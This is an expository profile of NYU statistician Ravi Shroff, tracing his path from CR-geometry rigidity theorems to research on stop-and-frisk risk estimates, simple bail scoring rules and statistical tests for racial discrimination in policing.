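# Ravi Shroff: from pure mathematics to the statistics of criminal-justice decisions

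## Shroff's career, from pure mathematics to applied statistics

Ravi Shroff is an associate professor of applied statistics at New York University (NYU). He studies decisions officials make about individuals, such as whether a police officer frisks a pedestrian or a judge detains a defendant before trial. He uses statistical methods to estimate how accurate those decisions are and whom they burden, and in some papers he evaluates algorithms in the same way. He does nearly all of this work with coauthors, most often Sharad Goel, a professor of public policy at Harvard.

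Shroff came late to the statistics of criminal-justice decisions. His doctorate is in pure mathematics, and his early papers are about the geometry of curved surfaces in spaces of complex numbers.

### Degrees and the thesis

Shroff earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics at the University of Washington, then a master's and a doctorate in mathematics at UC San Diego, according to his NYU Steinhardt faculty profile, *Ravi Shroff*. He completed the doctorate in 2011 under Peter Ebenfelt, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ravi Shroff*. The American Mathematical Society's *Doctoral Degrees Conferred 2010–2011* lists his thesis, "Rigidity Properties of CR Embeddings into Hyperquadrics".

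A point in $\mathbb{C}^{n+1}$ is a list of $n+1$ complex numbers, which have the form $a+bi$ with $i^2=-1$. One real equation in those numbers defines a real hypersurface, a curved sheet with one real dimension fewer than the space around it. The standard example is the unit sphere in $\mathbb{C}^2$, the set of pairs with $|z_1|^2+|z_2|^2=1$, which has three real dimensions in a space of four.

Multiplying a direction that runs along the sheet by $i$ can give another direction along the sheet or one that points off it. The sphere in $\mathbb{C}^2$ has three real dimensions, and at each point the directions that stay along it after the multiplication form a two-dimensional space. Mathematicians call this pattern of directions a CR structure (for Cauchy and Riemann). A CR embedding places one sheet inside another while preserving the pattern.

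A hyperquadric is a relative of the sphere with some of its plus signs switched to minus:

$$-|z_0|^2-\dots-|z_l|^2+|z_{l+1}|^2+\dots+|z_{N+1}|^2=0.$$

When $l=0$ and $z_0=1$, this is the ordinary unit sphere. The number $l$, called the signature, measures how much the surface bends in opposite directions, as a saddle does.

A sphere can always be embedded in a higher-dimensional one by appending zeros, so that $(z_1,z_2)$ becomes $(z_1,z_2,0,0)$. A rigidity theorem gives conditions under which every embedding must look more or less like this one. In *Partial Rigidity of CR Embeddings of Real Hypersurfaces into Hyperquadrics*, Ebenfelt and Shroff (2010) trace this kind of work back to Poincaré in the early twentieth century.

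Their paper, posted as a preprint in November 2010, fills a gap between two earlier results by Ebenfelt, Salah Baouendi and Xiaojun Huang. In the first, the sheet is not a hyperquadric but fits into a slightly larger one, and the target has the same signature. The embedding is then unique, apart from symmetries of the target. In the second, the target can have a larger signature, but the sheet must be a hyperquadric. The embedding can then vary, but its image must stay inside a flat complex plane of limited dimension. Ebenfelt and Shroff allowed both complications at once and proved that the image still lies in such a plane, provided neither complication is too large.

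The conclusion is strong. For example, if a sheet in $\mathbb{C}^7$ with signature 3 fits into a hyperquadric of the same signature in $\mathbb{C}^8$, it can also be embedded in a hyperquadric of signature 4 in a space of 1,001 complex dimensions only if its image lies in a plane of nine complex dimensions. The limit would still be nine if the space had a million dimensions. The theorem applies here because the extra dimension from $\mathbb{C}^7$ to $\mathbb{C}^8$ (1) and the extra signature (1) add up to less than the original signature (3).

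The proof has two steps. The first examines the directions in which the image bends within the larger space. If some available directions never appear in the bending or its successive rates of change, the image fits into a smaller plane. The second step compares the embedding with the economical one, into $\mathbb{C}^8$ in the example, and shows that the two bend similarly enough to limit how many directions the big embedding can use.

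Shroff's other mathematics paper has five authors, among them André Minor, who earned a doctorate in San Diego in the same year. *CR singular images of generic submanifolds under holomorphic maps* (Lebl, Minor and colleagues, 2012) studies surfaces on which the number of surviving directions jumps from one point to another. One of its theorems concerns the Bishop surfaces, a standard family of two-dimensional surfaces in $\mathbb{C}^2$. Near the point where the jump happens, all of them except the bowl $w=|z|^2$, and surfaces that a change of coordinates turns into it, are images of the ordinary real plane under a smooth complex map that sends only finitely many points to any one place.

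Both papers took a while to appear in journals. Academic Tree's *Ravi Shroff, Ph.D* dates the five-author paper to 2014, in *Arkiv för Matematik*, and the paper with Ebenfelt to 2015, in *Communications in Analysis and Geometry*. By then Shroff was publishing on other subjects. The earliest entries on his page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, are two 2015 conference papers on working out people's paths inside buildings.

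### From Canberra to Brooklyn

After his doctorate, Shroff was a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University's Mathematical Sciences Institute in Canberra. He also interned at Microsoft Research in New York City before joining NYU's Center for Urban Science and Progress (CUSP), according to the center's *researcher profiles*. At CUSP he earned his second master's degree, in applied urban science and informatics, and became a research scientist.

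CUSP was new. Maxmen (2012), in *Urban Science Centre Born in Big Apple*, reported that Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced it in April 2012, in a mostly vacant building in downtown Brooklyn, with the theoretical physicist Steven Koonin as its head. Its founders wanted to measure and model the city. Koonin (2014), in *Center for Urban Science and Progress*, described a center that would gather data on transport, power, water, health and public safety and use them to make cities run better. He expected it to have 50 senior researchers, 430 master's students and 100 doctoral candidates. Many of the problems he listed, such as traffic patterns, emissions and the condition of infrastructure, are engineering problems.

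The first class, in 2013, had 25 students. The degree took one year and centered on a two-semester project with a New York City agency on a real problem, according to Business Wire's *Mayor Bloomberg Welcomes NYU's Center for Urban Science & Progress*. To show how mixed the class was, the press release mentions two unnamed students, one who already held a mathematics doctorate and one who had studied studio art. The descriptions fit Shroff and Alex Chohlas-Wood, a studio art graduate with the same CUSP degree who now co-directs Goel's research lab.

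Shroff applied this training to records about people. His CUSP profile lists a study of how New York City allocated pre-kindergarten students and another of stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping pedestrians on suspicion and sometimes patting down their outer clothing for weapons. The stop-and-frisk project shaped much of his later work.

### Data & Society, Steinhardt and outside work

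In 2016–2017 Shroff was a fellow at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. His project there, according to Data & Society's *Ravi Shroff*, was to examine how city governments could design and use simple computational models. In October 2016 he published a blog post on the criminal-justice chapter of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's popular book about harmful algorithms, in which he noted "a few minor mischaracterizations and omissions". In April 2017 he published two joint pieces, one on simple decision rules in *Harvard Business Review* and one on making police searches of pedestrians more effective and less unequal. His solo paper on predictive models in children's services also dates from 2017.

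The fellowship ended with a talk in June 2017, Data & Society's *Databite No. 101*, in which Shroff argued that predictive tools should help a person decide but not replace that person. He was also interested in what judges and caseworkers actually do with a prediction, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

He was still a research scientist at the time of that talk. He later joined the faculty of NYU's Steinhardt School as an assistant professor of applied statistics and kept an appointment at CUSP. He is now an associate professor. The heading of his Steinhardt profile gives that rank, although the text below it still lists him as "Assistant", and NYU Shanghai's *Ravi Shroff* also gives the higher rank for his stay there in spring 2025.

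Shroff and Goel are both affiliated scholars of the Policing Project, a center at NYU's law school that works on police accountability. Shroff has also been a visiting scholar at Stanford and a consulting expert for the Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. The Policing Project's *Ravi Shroff*, which looks like an older account of his research, lists models for pretrial detention, ways to measure gunfire and how often people report it, and predictive tools for child welfare workers. The Steinhardt profile also lists the pretrial work, but in place of the other two topics it has measuring discrimination and studying how algorithms can assist human judgment.

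The list of funders has grown too. The Policing Project names the Knight Foundation and New York City's Administration for Children's Services. NYU Steinhardt also lists the National Science Foundation, Amazon and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds a good deal of American research on bail and sentencing. Shroff's work includes research on the kinds of decisions the children's services agency makes. Public agencies in this field often fund such research because they hold the data.

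Shroff held a fellowship at NYU Shanghai from February 3 to May 2, 2025. While there, he planned to write the first draft of a textbook on the statistical foundations of measuring discrimination and unfairness in decisions by people and by algorithms.

### Working with Sharad Goel

Goel also trained as a mathematician. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics from Cornell and was a senior researcher at Yahoo and Microsoft in New York City before joining the Stanford faculty. He and Shroff may have met at Microsoft, where both worked, but their biographies don't confirm it. They were working together by 2016 at the latest, when Goel, Justin Rao and Shroff published *Precinct or prejudice?*, a study of stop-and-frisk, in *The Annals of Applied Statistics*.

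Goel and Shroff wrote a 2017 article in the *New Criminal Law Review* with Maya Perelman and the legal scholar David Sklansky on what the stop-and-frisk results could mean for police departments and courts. Jongbin Jung, Sam Corbett-Davies and Johann Gaebler are coauthors of *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which introduced risk-adjusted regression, a way of comparing how officials treat different groups after adjusting only for each person's estimated risk. Gaebler was also a coauthor, with Hamed Nilforoshan, of a 2022 paper on mathematical definitions of fairness. Shroff has also published on related questions without Goel. He and João Souto-Maior found that differences in academic preparation do not fully explain why Black and white students enroll in advanced high school courses at different rates.

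At Stanford, Goel founded and directed the Computational Policy Lab, which combined statistical research on public policy with building software for public agencies. Its best-known project is probably the Stanford Open Policing Project. Cheryl Phillips, who teaches data journalism at Stanford, co-founded the project in 2017. It collected and released records of more than 100 million traffic stops, and Shroff co-wrote its national analysis of racial disparities with ten others. The lab has also worked with prosecutors, and Chohlas-Wood designed an algorithm to help them avoid implicit bias when deciding whether to charge someone.

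The lab has since moved to Harvard with Goel, who directs it with Chohlas-Wood. Its current home page, Computational Policy Lab's *Driving social impact through technical innovation*, lists Shroff as a researcher. Chohlas-Wood has held leading roles in the lab since 2018 and was previously director of analytics for the New York City Police Department, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Alex Chohlas-Wood*. He is now an assistant professor in Shroff's department at NYU.

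### Four statistical terms

**Ex ante risk** is the probability of an outcome, such as finding a weapon, given only the information available before the decision. An officer may have good grounds for a frisk and find nothing, or may find a gun by luck. In his slides for the 2017 law review article *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, Shroff therefore assesses a stop by how likely it was to succeed given what the officer knew at the time.

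**Logistic regression** is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several recorded factors. If $p$ is the probability and the $x$'s are the factors, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots$$

and a computer picks the $b$'s that best fit past cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b_0$ is −4 and that a suspicious bulge in a person's clothing adds 2. With every other factor at zero, the estimated chance of a weapon is then about 1.8 percent without the bulge and about 12 percent with it.

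The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The **odds ratio** is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If officers frisk 60 of every 100 people they stop from one group and 40 of every 100 from another, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds ratio is 2.25. The first group's frisk rate is only 1.5 times the second's, so anyone who reads an odds ratio as a ratio of rates will overstate the gap. The two ratios are nearly equal when the event is rare. Logistic regression gives odds ratios directly. In the invented example, the bulge multiplies the odds of a weapon by $e^2$, or about 7.4, when the other factors stay the same.

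A **risk assessment instrument** is a statistical tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or have some other bad outcome. A familiar example is COMPAS, which New York State has used in probation. The score estimates ex ante risk. Someone must separately decide what to do about a person with a given score, and choose the level at which a court or agency will act.

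## Predicting outcomes to guide police stops, bail and child welfare decisions

New York police officers recorded 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012. In 760,502 of them, the officer suspected the person of illegally carrying a weapon. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used these stops to estimate ex ante risk, which here means the chance of finding a weapon.

Weapon stops suit this purpose because it is fairly clear whether they succeeded. Arrests are harder to interpret because officers have some choice about whom to arrest, and they may stop someone over a suspected knife and then arrest them for drugs.

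### Estimating the chance of a weapon

After each stop, the officer fills in a form with the time, the place, a description of the person and the reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge". Goel and colleagues built a logistic regression from the items an officer could have known in advance, plus the precinct and a local **hit rate**. A hit rate is the share of stops or searches that find what the officer suspected. The local hit rate averages the previous year's weapon stops, giving more weight to those nearby. A stop one kilometer away counts about 61 percent as much as one at the same spot, and a stop two kilometers away about 14 percent.

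The effect of one factor can depend on another. For example, a suspicious object might be a better sign of a weapon on the subway than in public housing. The model therefore includes every pair of factors, for a total of 7,705 variables. Goel and colleagues trained it on 301,513 stops from 2009–2010 and tested it on 288,158 stops from 2011–2012.

The model was good at ranking stops by risk. In 83 percent of pairs consisting of one stop that found a weapon and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the stop that found the weapon. Its probabilities were also about right. In the 7,310 test stops with an estimated risk of 5 percent, officers found 367 weapons, or 5 percent.

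Many of the stops were long shots. Officers found a weapon in 3 percent of the test stops, but 43 percent of the stops had less than a 1 percent chance of finding one. The figures differ a lot by race:

| People stopped | Hit rate | Stops with under a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 11% | 19% |

Much of this gap comes from where the stops took place. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people, but within the same precinct and type of location it was about twice as high on average. To adjust for other circumstances, Goel and colleagues recalculated the risk for each stop of a Black person as if the person had been white and everything else the same. The average risk rose from 2.5 to 3.8 percent. They took this as a sign that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence, though they couldn't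 tell whether the cause was prejudice or mistaken beliefs about who carries weapons.

They then ranked the test stops from most to least likely to turn up a weapon. The top 6 percent yielded half of the weapons, and the top 58 percent yielded 90 percent. Black people made up 61 percent of those stopped for weapons, but only 44 percent of those in the top tenth of stops.

After several court rulings against stop-and-frisk, and the election of a mayor who opposed it, weapon stops in the last four months of the year fell from 33,683 in 2012 to 3,985 in 2013. The hit rate rose from 3 to 11 percent. Officers had become more selective, but these rates imply that they found fewer than half as many weapons as in the same months of 2012. As a rough comparison, Goel and colleagues estimated that the 3,985 stops their model ranked highest would have had a hit rate of 17 percent.

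### A score that an officer can add up

Officers can't work through 7,705 variables on the street, so Goel and colleagues reduced the model to a **simple scoring rule**, which adds a few small whole-number points and compares the sum with a threshold.

They first refitted the model with only 18 reasons for a stop, the 77 precincts and three types of location: public housing, public transit and everywhere else. They also required that no reason lower the estimated risk. Thirteen reasons, including "furtive movements", then got a weight of zero and dropped out. Rounding the other five weights to whole numbers eliminated two more. A suspicious object is worth 3 points (rounded from 2.6). Sights and sounds of criminal activity (0.8) and a suspicious bulge (0.6) are worth 1 point each.

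The precinct and the type of location go into the threshold. If $T$ is the citywide standard, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights for the precinct and the location type, the officer makes the stop only if

$$\text{points}\ \ge\ T-\beta-\gamma.$$

In an invented example, an officer considers a stop in public housing, where $T=0.5$, $\beta=-1.2$ and $\gamma=-0.5$, so the threshold is 2.2. The officer notices a suspicious bulge and hears what sounds like a crime. Together these score 2 points, which is below the threshold, so the officer lets the person go. A suspicious object alone would have scored 3 points and justified the stop. On a street in another precinct, where $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0$, the threshold is 0.2 and the bulge alone would be enough. Officers usually patrol one area per shift, so they would have only one threshold to remember.

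This rule finds half the weapons with 8 percent of the stops, compared with 6 percent for the full model. It does much worse with a single threshold for the whole city. The local thresholds are generally highest in high-crime, mostly minority neighborhoods, because officers there made so many stops without finding a weapon.

### Auditing "reasonable suspicion"

A court could also use the estimates to review stops that officers have already made. The Fourth Amendment requires "reasonable suspicion" for a stop, which means specific facts and more than a hunch. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, the 2013 case over stop-and-frisk, legal experts sorted the officers' recorded reasons by hand and classed about 6 percent of all stops as unjustified. The judge, Shira Scheindlin, thought the true share was probably much higher. In *Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System*, Goel, Rao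 and Shroff (2016) suggested counting suspicion as reasonable only if the chance of finding a weapon was above some level, such as 1 percent. At that level, 43 percent of the weapon stops fail the test.

In their 2017 law review article, Goel, Perelman, Shroff and Sklansky applied the method to four plaintiffs in *Floyd*. One was Devin Almonor, a 13-year-old whom police stopped in Harlem because he fit a description and made furtive movements. His estimated chance of having a weapon was 3 percent, and Scheindlin ruled the stop unreasonable. Goel and his colleagues point out that if 3 percent is too low to justify a stop, then so were the chances in about 80 percent of the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one ruling, which Scheindlin based on the facts of the encounter and not on a probability.

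In the article, Goel, Perelman, Shroff and Sklansky also propose changing the law so that courts assess stop-and-frisk as a program. Courts usually consider one stop at a time and accept almost any plausible reason for it. Under their proposal, if a department's own records show that some kind of stop rarely finds weapons and falls mostly on minorities, and the department keeps making those stops, a court could count that as evidence of intentional discrimination.

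### Objections to the stop estimates

The model can't be applied to anyone on the street, because the data cover only people whom officers chose to stop. Goel and colleagues therefore have the officer first decide to stop someone in the usual way and then check the score, which can cancel a stop but never add one. If officers changed their habits, the department would have to refit the model.

The forms are a more serious problem because officers fill them in after they know whether the person had a weapon. An officer who has just found a knife may be quicker to remember a "suspicious object". According to the law article, there is no sign that officers do this widely. Most weapon stops found nothing, and stops for other reasons often did find weapons, so officers weren't simply choosing the suspected crime to match the result. But according to a footnote, they might have chosen among the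 listed reasons to match it. In Almonor's case, a computerized form completed the next day mentioned a suspicious bulge that was missing from the original, and the officer later testified that he had not seen one. Three of the rule's five possible points come from "suspicious object", so even a modest tendency to add it after finding a weapon would make the rule look better than it is.

About 10 percent of the weapons were guns, and most of the others were knives. When Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis for guns alone, 95 percent of the stops had less than a 1 percent chance of finding one. The ranking still helped, but less than it did for all weapons, because finding most of the guns required the top 12 percent of stops.

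Police might also argue that the main purpose of frequent stops is to deter people from carrying weapons, not to find them. Goel and colleagues reply that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason for the stops, and that a tactic can work and still be illegal. This is a good answer on the law, but they didn't measure whether more people would carry weapons if police made fewer stops.

No court has said what percentage counts as reasonable suspicion. Goel and colleagues note that because New York has strict gun laws, even a 1 percent chance that someone has a weapon may be ten or more times the rate in the general population. They think a standard based on that comparison would be too lenient, but leave the decision to the courts.

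### A general recipe, tested on bail

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), Jung, Concannon, Shroff, Goel and colleagues turned this kind of rule into a general method called "select, regress and round". They first select a handful of factors by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the prediction. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of weak factors toward zero. Finally, they rescale the weights so that the largest is, say, 3 or −3, and round each to a whole number. Weights of 1.8, 1.1 and −0.4 would become 3, 2 and −1.

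They tested the method on bail decisions and on 21 public datasets, with tasks such as spotting malignant tumors, judging credit risks and telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. On the 21 public datasets, rules with five factors ranked a random pair of cases correctly 87 percent of the time on average. Logistic regression with all the factors did about as well. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 92 percent. The rules did badly on one set of chess endgames, where adding up factors is a poor guide to who can win.

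Jung and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why so little accuracy is lost. They treat the simplification as random noise added to a full model's scores. If the full model ranks a share $A$ of pairs correctly, the simple rule ranks

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

of them correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each outcome group. In the 21 datasets $\gamma$ averaged 0.22. At that level, a model that gets 90 percent of pairs right drops only to about 88 percent.

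The bail data covered 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69 percent of the defendants without bail and set bail for the rest. The only risk judges there could legally consider was that a defendant would miss court.

The first rule that the method produced had five factors, among them unstable housing. This may predict missed court dates, but using it would count against poor defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and past missed court dates:

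| Age | Points | Past missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

Under the rule, anyone with fewer than 3.5 points is released. A 35-year-old who has missed court once scores 3 and is released, as is a 60-year-old who has missed court ten times. A 25-year-old who has missed court once scores 4 and has to post bail.

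Though crude, the rule did about as well as models that used all 64 recorded factors. The researchers estimated that following it would release 79 percent of defendants without bail and slightly reduce the share who missed court, from 13.3 to 13.0 percent. One reason is that the rule is consistent, whereas some of the judges released more than 90 percent of defendants and others only half.

The size of the gain depends on the version of the rule. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) used a finer scale and a different cutoff in an earlier preprint, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. They estimated that 84 percent of defendants would go free and that missed court dates would rise slightly, to 13.6 percent.

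### Outcomes that nobody observed

These results are estimates because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers used the real outcome when the judge and the rule agreed, and a model's prediction when they disagreed. Suppose the judge and the rule agree on three defendants, one of whom missed court. They disagree on two others, and the model predicts that those two have a 70 and a 30 percent chance of missing court under the rule. The estimated rate of missing court under the rule is then (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5, or 40 percent.

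This works only if the data include everything important that judges know. But a judge sees the defendant in person. If judges set bail for people who seem unreliable, the ones they release will be safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

Jung and colleagues checked this in two ways. They repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases and got a missed-court rate of about 12 to 14 percent each time, even for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80 percent of cases. They also tested how the estimates would change if a hidden yes-or-no trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point, which is small but more than the 0.3-point improvement they reported. It is safer to conclude that the rule would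 release ten more defendants out of every hundred with about the same rate of missed court dates.

Some of the same researchers found a weakness in the second check. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) created artificial bail data in which they knew what every defendant would do under either decision. They then hid most of the factors and tried to recover the truth. The ranges from the hidden-trait check often missed it and were about equally wide however much information was hidden. This was a harsh test, since the real study had 64 factors and the artificial data kept at most three.

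Their alternative, which they developed with Shroff and Goel, gives each defendant a hidden trait $u$ that can take any value. It uses three equations of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,m+c\,u.$$

In the first, $p$ is the chance of missing court after release, in the second, the chance of missing court with bail, and in the third, the chance that the judge sets bail. In each, $m$ is the ordinary estimate from the recorded factors. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ can differ between ten groups of defendants, from low to high risk. Nobody observes $u$, so the method starts with a broad range of possible values for all the unknowns, gives more weight to combinations that fit the data, and produces a range of likely results.

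On the artificial data, these ranges contained the true missed-court rates at all three levels of hidden information. But the researchers had generated that data with logistic regressions, which suits a method built from similar equations. On the real cases, the ranges widened as a policy moved further from what judges did. Some policies still released more people than the judges and had fewer missed court dates. Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) published a later version of this work as *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*.

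Missing information can even reverse a ranking of defendants by risk. Suppose that young men are the riskiest defendants, and that judges set bail for all of them and release everyone else. If the data include age but not sex, the only young people with a known outcome after release are women, who in this example rarely miss court. Young defendants will then look safer to release than older ones, though as a group they are riskier. Jung and colleagues think such reversals are unlikely to matter much in practice. For example, a model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same factor still ranks people in the right order.

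### Judges, caseworkers and risk assessment instruments

Shroff has also studied how judges decide without a rule. In 2022 he and Konstantinos Vamvourellis published a study of decision fatigue at arraignments, the first court appearances where judges decide on bail. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner. If judges were tired or hungry, the rates should have recovered after the break, but they didn't, and any effect of fatigue was small.

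In a 2017 article, Shroff drew on his work with New York's Administration for Children's Services to show how a data scientist's technical choices can affect families. Because the data scientist may be the only person at an agency who understands the algorithm, Shroff recommended that data scientists talk often with managers and child welfare experts and use an ethical framework to weigh costs and benefits. The decision to drop housing from the bail rule came out of a similar discussion.

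In a chapter on risk assessment instruments, Goel, Shroff, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Slobogin examine complaints that these tools are inaccurate, racially biased, opaque and dehumanizing. They favor the instruments on accuracy because, in decades of comparisons, statistical formulas have generally predicted behavior better than experts have.

Eric Holder's objection is about justice more than accuracy. In a 2014 speech as US attorney general, he said that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice" and warned that scores based on education, neighborhood or social background could make unfair disparities worse. Goel and colleagues accept that a tool can work well overall and still miss what matters in a particular case. They note that courts generally let such tools inform a judge's decision but not replace it. They also doubt that human discretion improves the results. In a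 randomized trial in Philadelphia, a tool for setting the terms of supervision reduced the burden on parolees without a significant rise in reoffending.

Recent evidence from Texas gives some support to both sides. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analyzed 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates in Harris County decided between 2020 and 2025. Two similar cases got the same ruling 76 percent of the time when one magistrate handled both, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did, which is hard to call individualized justice. But depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of decisions didn't fit any good simple model. Manchanda and colleagues looked up a sample of these and traced every one to an error in the records, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the data left out. Holder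 wanted judges to consider such unrecorded details, while the bail estimates have to assume that they are unimportant. The study doesn't show whether a rule would have done better, because it compares the magistrates' rulings with each other and not with what defendants did after release.

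## Measuring racial discrimination in police stops and frisks

New York police found weapons less often when they stopped Black people than when they stopped white people, which suggests that they stopped Black people on weaker evidence. US law has two definitions of discrimination that might apply.

**Disparate treatment** is intentional discrimination, including decisions based on a protected trait such as race. The Fourteenth Amendment prohibits government officials from engaging in it, and the court in *Floyd* ruled that New York's police had violated the amendment. **Disparate impact** is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the decision maker intended.

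*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) uses *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the leading case on disparate impact, as its model. In 1955 Duke Power began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found that a diploma had little to do with job performance, so the rule was illegal even without proof that the company meant to exclude anyone.

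*Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes three possible stages of a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a policy burdens one group more than others. The defendant must then show that a legitimate goal justifies the difference. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a workable policy that serves the goal equally well and does less harm.

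This protection comes from statutes covering areas such as jobs, housing and credit, not from the Constitution. Grossman and colleagues call police departments' liability under it "highly theoretical and contested", so most of the police findings below are more relevant to policy than to lawsuits.

The federal statutes still stand in 2026, but President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability (Banks and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*). Legal scholars also disagree about whether the doctrine can deal with algorithms. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) reject the common view that it can't.

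### Adjusting for too little or too much

Researchers usually look for discrimination with a regression that compares groups after adjusting for other factors. Leaving out a relevant factor causes **omitted-variable bias**. Suppose loan officers consider payment history, which differs by race on average, but the data don't include it. The regression may then suggest discrimination where there is none.

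The obvious remedy, adjusting for everything on record in what statisticians call a kitchen-sink regression, can cause **included-variable bias**. This bias arises when the comparison adjusts for factors that do not justify the decision and so hides a disparity. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, who named the problem, used *Griggs* as an example.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn that example into a small mathematical model. Half the workers are Black, half are white, and half of the whole workforce has a diploma. Nobody without a diploma gets promoted. For those who have one, the chance of promotion equals the share of workers with less experience, so someone with more experience than 70 percent of the workforce has a 70 percent chance. Experience is unrelated to race and to diplomas. If $\rho$ is the correlation between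 being Black and having a diploma, then among workers with the same experience

$$\text{Black promotion rate}-\text{white promotion rate}=\frac{\rho}{2}$$

on average.

If $\rho=-0.4$ and a company has 1,000 workers of each race, then 300 of the Black workers and 700 of the white workers have diplomas. Half of the diploma holders in each group get promoted, so the promotion rate is 15 percent for Black workers (150 people) and 35 percent for white workers (350 people), a gap of 20 percentage points.

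If the regression also adjusts for the diploma, the gap disappears. Black and white diploma holders with the same experience have the same chance of promotion, and workers without a diploma have none. This result correctly shows no disparate treatment, because the company in the model ignores race. But the regression is not a valid test of disparate impact, because adjusting for the diploma assumes that the rule the workers are challenging is justified.

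Included-variable bias can hide intentional discrimination too. US lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining. A regression that adjusted for the borrower's neighborhood would not detect this discrimination.

### The outcome test and the national study of traffic stops

The economist Gary Becker suggested the **outcome test**, which looks at how decisions turn out instead of how often officials make them. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black applicants it accepts should repay their loans more often than the white applicants it accepts. In police searches, by contrast, a lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers needed less evidence to search its members. The comparison of weapon hit rates in New York was an outcome test.

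Jung and colleagues use an invented example to show how the test can mislead. White loan applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. The bank lends to anyone with at least a 90 percent chance. White borrowers then repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent, so the bank appears to demand more of Black applicants even though it applies the same standard to everyone. This problem, known as **infra-marginality**, arises because the repayment rate is an average over everyone who passed the cutoff, whereas a double standard affects people close to it.

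The threshold test is meant to get around this by using search rates and hit rates together to estimate how risk varies within each group and how much risk officers require before they search. But the results depend partly on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, not just on the data. Jung and colleagues also think the test is too technical for many people who might want to use it.

Shroff and his ten coauthors used both tests in their 2020 study of nearly 100 million US traffic stops. Searches of Hispanic drivers found contraband less often than searches of white drivers, but the hit rates for Black and white drivers were closer, so the outcome test was ambiguous for Black drivers. The threshold test indicated that officers searched both Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than they required to search white drivers.

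To study the decision to stop someone, the researchers compared stops made at the same time of evening in months when it was light and months when it was dark. Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, when it is harder to see who is driving, which suggests that race influenced stops in daylight. This assumes that the mix of drivers on the road at a given hour, and how they drive, doesn't change much with the light. The researchers also found that searches of white, Black and Hispanic drivers fell after states legalized recreational marijuana, but the bar for searching Black and Hispanic drivers remained lower than for white drivers.

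### How risk-adjusted regression works

For frisks, **risk-adjusted regression** has three steps:

1. Use everything recorded before the frisk to estimate each person's ex ante risk $r$, the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. The model learns from people whom officers frisked, since nobody knows what the others were carrying.
2. Compare frisk rates between groups, adjusting for $r$ and nothing else.
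3. Work out how far errors in the risk estimates could change the answer.

In the 2019 text, the regression for the comparison is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_{\text{group}}+g(r),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a frisk and $g$ describes how that chance changes with risk. The number $\theta$ is zero for white people. For any other group, $e^{\theta}$ is the odds ratio between its members and white people with the same risk. If the ratio is 2 and a white person with some level of risk has a 50 percent chance of a frisk, a member of the other group with the same risk has a 67 percent chance.

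Analysts using a risk model don't have to decide which factors are proxies for race. The model can include a person's neighborhood, for example, which affects the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict whether the person has a weapon. The model can also include race. Leaving out a protected trait can distort the estimates, as when a model that omits sex overstates women's risk of reoffending. Grossman and colleagues warn, however, that including race could hide disparate treatment by officers who use it as a shortcut for guessing risk. In the New York data, including race barely changed the risk estimates.

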